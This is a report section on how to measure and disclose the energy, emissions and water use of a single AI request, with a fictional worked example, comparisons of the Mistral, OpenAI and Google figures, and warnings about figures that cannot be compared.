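No official form exists for reporting the footprint of a single AI request, so a company that wants to publish that footprint has to build its own form from the checklist and the standards. In the example below, a hosting company runs an open model that another developer trained, and meters one of its servers for one busy hour. The company and all its figures are fictional.

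### A worked report

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| 1. Task and modality | Text answers to questions about product manuals, in English, with thinking on |
| 2. Tokens per request | 400 prompt (none cached), 250 generated, 150 thinking; output cap 2,000 |
| 3. Hardware | One server in a named data centre; eight GPUs with 80 GB each; no power cap |
| 4. Operating conditions | Names and versions of the model and serving program; 16-bit parameters; 18,000 requests in the hour; 64 in progress on average, 128 at most; 12.8 seconds per answer |
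| 5. Measurement | Plug meter on the whole server (±3 per cent); GPU energy counters for the GPUs' share |
| 6. System boundary | Server, cooling and power losses; separate lines for idle time, hardware manufacture and training |
| 7. Units | Wh, g of CO2-equivalent and mL of water per request |
| Functional unit, with quality (L.1801) | One answer with the token counts above; 92 per cent correct on a named test of 500 questions |
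| PUE and WUE (ISO/IEC 30134) | PUE 1.2 (±0.05), category 3; WUE 0.3 litres per kWh; both yearly |
| Electricity factors (L.1801) | 400 g/kWh for the grid; 100 g/kWh by contract, matched by the year; 1 litre of water per kWh at the power stations |
| Allocation (L.1801) | Hardware by time, over 43,800 hours |
| Life cycle stages (L.1801) | Deployment counted under use |
| Period | Measured in October 2026; valid until June 2027 |

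In L.1801, ITU recommends the note on deployment because some publications count deployment under production. The expiry date is based on *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, which asks providers to refresh their data within two quarters.

The server draws 6.0 kW during the hour, and the GPUs account for 4.5 kW of that. Dividing by 18,000 requests gives a different result for each boundary:

| What the figure counts | Total energy | Energy per request |
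|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4.5 kWh | 0.25 Wh |
| Whole server | 6.0 kWh | 0.33 Wh |
| Server, cooling and power losses | 6.0 × 1.2 = 7.2 kWh | 0.40 Wh |
| The same, plus one idle hour | 7.2 + 2.0 × 1.2 = 9.6 kWh | 0.53 Wh |

The last row assumes that the server is idle at 2 kW for one hour for every hour it works. Under L.1801, users share the full impact of shared equipment, so a company that gives 0.40 Wh as its main figure should print 0.53 Wh next to it.

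In joules, 0.40 Wh is 1,440 J. The model generated 400 tokens, including thinking tokens, so it used 3.6 J per generated token. Dividing by only the 250 visible tokens would give 5.8 J, and dividing by all 800 tokens, including the prompt, would give 1.8 J.

For the 0.40 Wh case, the electricity emits 0.16 g at the grid's 400 g/kWh (location-based), or 0.04 g at the contractual 100 g/kWh (market-based). Making the server emitted 4,380 kg, which is 100 g an hour over five years (43,800 hours), or about 0.006 g per request. Manufacturing is 3 per cent of the location-based total and 12 per cent of the market-based one. If the server is idle half the time, manufacturing emissions per request double to 0.011 g. Each request uses 0.10 mL of water on site (0.33 Wh × 0.3 litres per kWh) and 0.40 mL at the power stations.

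Training emissions are harder to estimate because the model's developer has published no energy figure. The company instead uses the default factors in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, which are 0.1 kg of CO2-equivalent per million tokens for a large cloud provider and 0.5 kg for an unknown one. For 800 tokens, that is 0.08 g or 0.4 g, half or two and a half times the location-based electricity emissions. Training emissions are therefore too large to exclude as insignificant, and they belong on their own line because the two estimates differ fivefold.

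For the uncertainty analysis, the meter's 3 per cent uncertainty and the PUE's 4 per cent combine to about 5 per cent, which gives a range of 0.38 to 0.42 Wh. The number of requests affects the result much more. If only 9,000 had arrived and the server had drawn 4.2 kW, each would have used 0.56 Wh.

Readers can check whether the figures in such a report are consistent. At 18,000 requests an hour, five arrive every second, and if each takes 12.8 seconds, 64 are in progress at once, which matches item 4. If the company had reported 16 in progress, at least one of those three numbers would be wrong. The GPUs average about 560 W each, which is plausible for chips with a 700 W limit. A buyer can also convert the result into the framework's units, 0.50 Wh per 1,000 tokens and 0.20 kg of CO2-equivalent per million tokens, but these figures apply only to requests with a similar mix of prompt and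 output.

The report ends with its compliance statement:

> This report partially complies with Recommendation ITU-T L.1801 (02/2026). The training figure comes from a generic factor and has no energy value, because the model's developer has published none. The report omits data transmission, data storage, buildings, cooling plant and hardware disposal, because the company has no estimates for them. The main result of 0.40 Wh excludes idle time, and including it raises the figure to 0.53 Wh.

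### Mistral, OpenAI and Google, item by item

Real disclosures give much less detail. The French developer Mistral AI published a life cycle study of its model Mistral Large 2 in July 2025, summarised in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025). OpenAI's figure comes from a June 2025 blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Google's comes from the Gemini study.

| Disclosure | Task and tokens (1, 2) | Hardware and conditions (3, 4) | Measurement (5) | Boundary (6) | Units (7) |
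|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: 1.14 g per answer | Answer of 400 tokens; no prompt length | None | Life cycle study; some data approximated | Servers, cooling, manufacture; training separate; no user devices | Carbon (location-based), water, metals; no energy |
| OpenAI: 0.34 Wh per query | "Average" query; no token counts | None | None | None | Energy and water; no carbon |
| Google: 0.24 Wh per prompt | Median text prompt; no token counts | Its own chips, whole fleet; no batch sizes | Metered in production | Accelerators, host, idle machines, cooling and power losses; manufacture in the carbon figure only | Energy, carbon (market-based), on-site water |

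Mistral uses the widest boundary and is the only company to state the answer length. It carried out its study with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency ADEME, and two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. An answer from its assistant Le Chat also uses 45 mL of water and depletes metals and minerals equivalent to 0.16 mg of antimony. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* gives the study a B and counts the outside review in its favour.

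The missing energy figure is a serious gap. If all 1.14 g came from electricity at 400 g/kWh, the answer would have used 2.9 Wh. On the French grid, at 21.7 g/kWh, it would have used 53 Wh, which is hard to believe for 400 tokens. So either the machines ran on a more carbon-intensive grid or manufacture makes up much of the total, but the announcement doesn't include enough information to tell which. Mistral calls the study a first approximation and says it had to approximate the embodied impacts of GPUs, although they are a significant part of the result.

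Mistral's 1.14 g is about 16 times Google's footprint, using the location-based estimate for Google of about 0.06 g for electricity and 0.01 g for the rest. Dividing by Google's own figure of 0.03 g gives a misleading ratio of 38, because that figure is market-based. Some of the remaining difference probably reflects answer length, model size and batching, but a reader can't separate their effects.

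Mistral's training figures for Large 2 are 20,400 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, 281,000 cubic metres of water and 660 kg of antimony-equivalent. The announcement labels them as the footprint of training, but also says the model generated them "after 18 months of usage", as of January 2025. Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, so customers cannot have been using it for all 18 months, and it is unclear whether the figures include any inference. If they cover only training, the emissions equal the marginal emissions of about 18 billion 400-token answers.

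The ratios between the impacts are also odd. Water use per gram of CO2-equivalent is 14 mL for training and 39 mL for the answer, and metal depletion per gram is over four times as high for the answer. Differences in electricity and hardware between sites could explain this, and a breakdown by site would show whether they do.

Mistral proposes that developers publish the total footprint of training and the marginal footprint of inference, with the ratio of inference to the whole life cycle as an optional disclosure. This is a workable minimum, but a buyer who wants to divide the training footprint among the model's answers also needs the ratio. Carbone 4 would go further by having technology companies disclose a "green share" of their customer portfolios, to reflect what clients use AI for.

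OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh for an average query fills in only one of the checklist's seven items, the unit. Hugging Face points out that OpenAI's post does not identify the model, the modality or the length of an average query, so nobody can use the figure to compare ChatGPT with another service or to choose between OpenAI's own models. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher who has long studied AI's energy use, said in Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* that a rigorous answer would be a range.

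The figure agrees with outside estimates of about 0.3 Wh. This makes its magnitude plausible but doesn't establish the measurement boundary, since a GPU-only figure for a larger model could be about the same. If "average" means the arithmetic mean, readers can multiply it by the number of queries to get a total, which they cannot do with Google's median. A billion queries a day would use 340 MWh, an average draw of 14 MW. If Altman meant a typical query, this calculation isn't valid.

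Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, estimate how far typical per-query figures understate total electricity use. They compare OpenAI's average and Google's median with a Microsoft Research median of 0.31 Wh, which was modelled for a large service rather than metered. They then simulate a university's use of AI, with requests of varying length from six kinds of task run on four plausible model designs. The highest-energy tenth of requests used about 60 per cent of the electricity. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts users type left out 70 per cent of the total under present use and 93 per cent in a scenario for 2030, partly because one prompt to an agent sets off many model calls.

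They acknowledge that their task mix is an assumption. Their estimate for a university with 20,000 students ranges from 3.1 to 47.1 MWh a year, with a mean of 17.3, so the size of the error is much less certain than its direction.

### Disclosures since 2025

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* records marginal progress in 2026. In April, Amazon's cloud division launched a console that gives customers externally verified emissions figures by service and region, but not per token. Microsoft's dashboard for cloud customers does not report AI emissions separately.

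Training disclosures have improved more. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measures the footprint of building a language model in several stages, including data generation and the further training after the first run. It recommends that developers publish a figure for each stage, or at least give the footprint of development as a multiple of the final run's. Meta's figure of 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3.3 is location-based. The market-based figure is zero, which on its own would suggest that training emitted nothing.

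### How many developers disclose anything

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, sorted 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025 into three groups. "Direct" disclosure means the developer published energy or emissions, even if only estimated from the chips' rated power. "Indirect" means outsiders could estimate them from the computing used in training or from downloadable weights. The rest disclosed nothing useful. Direct disclosure was absent until 2019, peaked at 10 per cent of the models released in 2022, and then fell. By the first quarter of 2025, most new notable models again disclosed nothing useful.

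They also looked at how much the models were used. On OpenRouter, a platform through which developers reach many companies' models, 84 per cent of the tokens in May 2025 went through models with no environmental disclosure, 14 per cent through models with indirect disclosure and 2 per cent through models with direct disclosure. Of the 20 most used models, three disclosed indirectly and only Llama 3.3 disclosed directly. Its disclosure covers training, so even its users had no official figure for the footprint of an answer. OpenRouter's traffic does not include people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps.

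Kim and colleagues apply the 84 per cent figure to commercial large models released since 2022. This may be a misreading of the OpenRouter result, in which 84 per cent was a share of tokens on one platform in one month. The corresponding share of the 20 models was 80 per cent.

Newer counts show little change. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), published in December, found "little to no information" on environmental impact, and the developers thought to use the most computing power were the most secretive about it. Wang and colleagues' rate of under 0.2 per cent for Hugging Face understates disclosure, because many of the platform's two million entries are copies or conversions. By late October 2026, Bahi had found per-query figures from only three companies, Google, OpenAI and Mistral, and no published measurements from any provider of closed video models or frontier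 agents.

### Estimating closed models from outside

The most ambitious attempt to fill the gap is CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), in which Sustainable AI Group matches closed models to open ones with similar performance. The group measured more than 20 open models, from 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, varying the batch size and number of chips.

For the same task, estimated energy use varied more than 30-fold between models. A typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat. In about one in five comparisons between two models, the cheaper one used more energy, so buyers cannot rely on price to judge energy use. Newer models were not noticeably more efficient than older ones.

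CLEER's dashboard counts idle capacity, cooling, and the manufacture of hardware and buildings, which is more than most estimates include. However, its default carbon settings are pessimistic, assuming electricity from on-site gas generators at 640 g/kWh and a PUE of 1.45. With these settings, the request in the worked report would emit 0.31 g instead of 0.16 g, although the server would use the same energy. Users can change both settings, so anyone quoting a carbon figure from the dashboard should state the values used.

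The method's main weakness is that a service may generate text quickly either because its model is small or because the provider runs a large model in small batches, which uses more energy per token. If CLEER mistakes the second case for the first, its estimate will be too low. The group also calibrated its estimates on the few disclosures that providers have made, so agreement with those disclosures would not independently confirm the estimates.

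The dashboard also assigns every model the same number of tokens. A model that produces long reasoning therefore looks as energy-efficient as one that answers directly, unless users multiply the energy per token by their own token counts. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) describes the dashboard as estimating relative energy intensity, and it is safer to use for a rough ranking than for a footprint to two decimal places.

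A customer with token logs can make a simpler estimate. With the defaults for large cloud providers in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, the worked request comes to

(400 × 0.32 + 400 × 0.96) ÷ 1,000 × 1.10 = 0.56 Wh

which is close to the company's 0.53 Wh with idle time. The defaults for an unknown provider give 1.75 Wh. A customer who could not see the 150 thinking tokens would get 0.40 Wh from the first set and match the company's main figure by accident. The framework's fixed factors also tend to be too low for long prompts and agents.

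The methods can give very different results for agents. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) applied two of them to the same logs from coding agents. EcoLogits, which counts only generated tokens, gave 9.9 kWh. The paper's own model, which also counts the repeated reading of stored context, gave a central estimate about 25 times as high. Matching the two methods' PUE values only reduced the ratio from 25.1 to 23.3, and quadrupling the assumed batch size lowered the paper's own estimate by about 2 per cent. Most of the gap probably comes from the context that a coding agent rereads at every step. The logs were also incomplete, with no model name for 82 of the 106 tasks that an agent delegated.

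Estimates for ordinary requests are more accurate on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. In *MÖVE*'s comparison of EcoLogits with software readings, the readings for single runs ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 times the estimate. A Microsoft study that the framework cites found that tests outside production overstate inference energy by a factor of 4 to 20, mainly because they handle one request at a time.

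### How TokWatt labels published figures

Bahi's database, TokWatt, records what each of its published estimates counts. Bahi marks accelerators, host, idle capacity, cooling and power losses, and manufacture as counted, approximated, partly counted, left out or not specified. Each row also gives the token counts, if known, and where the estimate appears in the source.

Bahi then scales the estimates to a common boundary of server plus cooling and power losses, multiplying accelerator-only figures by 1.72 and server figures without overhead by 1.13. In the worked report, 0.25 Wh becomes 0.43 Wh and 0.33 Wh becomes 0.38 Wh, both within 8 per cent of the true 0.40 Wh. The scaling works here because the fictional server divides its power in much the same way as Google's machines.

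For each task, Bahi selects comparable estimates and takes their median as the reference value:

| Task | Reference (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates behind the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3 |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 |
| One short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 |
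| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |

The worked request, at 0.40 Wh, sits near the short chat answer, as it should with only 150 thinking tokens.

A narrow range in this table can mean that there are few estimates. The range for long documents is narrower than the one for short answers, but it is based on three estimates from two sources. Of the 19 reference values in the database, 12 depend on a single source. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reference value for a reasoning answer come from *How Hungry is AI?*, which assumed a batch size of 8, so if that guess is wrong, the reference value is too.

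The database's value for a short chat answer, 0.34 Wh, is the median of seven estimates. One of them is OpenAI's figure, also 0.34 Wh, which has no stated boundary. The median is therefore probably OpenAI's own figure, so the match does not support that figure. Replacing it would change the median little, because the neighbouring estimates are close. Bahi warns against using the database to rank commercial products or prepare compliance reports.

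### Signs that a figure is not comparable

A missing PUE is a small problem, because a reader can apply 1.1 and 1.5 and publish both results. Other gaps leave nothing to work with:

- The unit is "a query" or "a prompt", and there is no token count. It may not even be clear whether a query is one message or a whole conversation.
- The figure is "typical" or "average", and the author does not say whether that is the mean or the median.
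- The figure is per token, but the author does not say which tokens. In the worked report the choice moves the result from 1.8 to 5.8 J.
- The boundary is absent, or consists of a phrase such as "total energy". The worked server gives 0.25 or 0.53 Wh depending on what counts.
- There are grams but no watt-hours, and no carbon intensity or accounting method to work back from.
- An estimate for a closed model has several decimal places and no range, and its author does not state the assumed model size.
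- The figure has no measurement date, or describes a model that the service has since replaced.
- The only unit is a household comparison. Garland and Heneghan criticise a newspaper article that equated 100 chatbot questions with heating a burrito, because it multiplied a median by 100.

Tracing a figure's citations back to the first source also helps. For years, articles repeated that a ChatGPT request uses 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced this to a 2023 interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said that an exchange with a language model "likely cost 10 times more" than a keyword search. An analyst combined the remark with Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search. Hennessy was talking about cost, and he had no connection with OpenAI. In April 2025, Luccioni and colleagues checked 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy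 use and found that 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison, and 5 told readers that the true figure was unknown.
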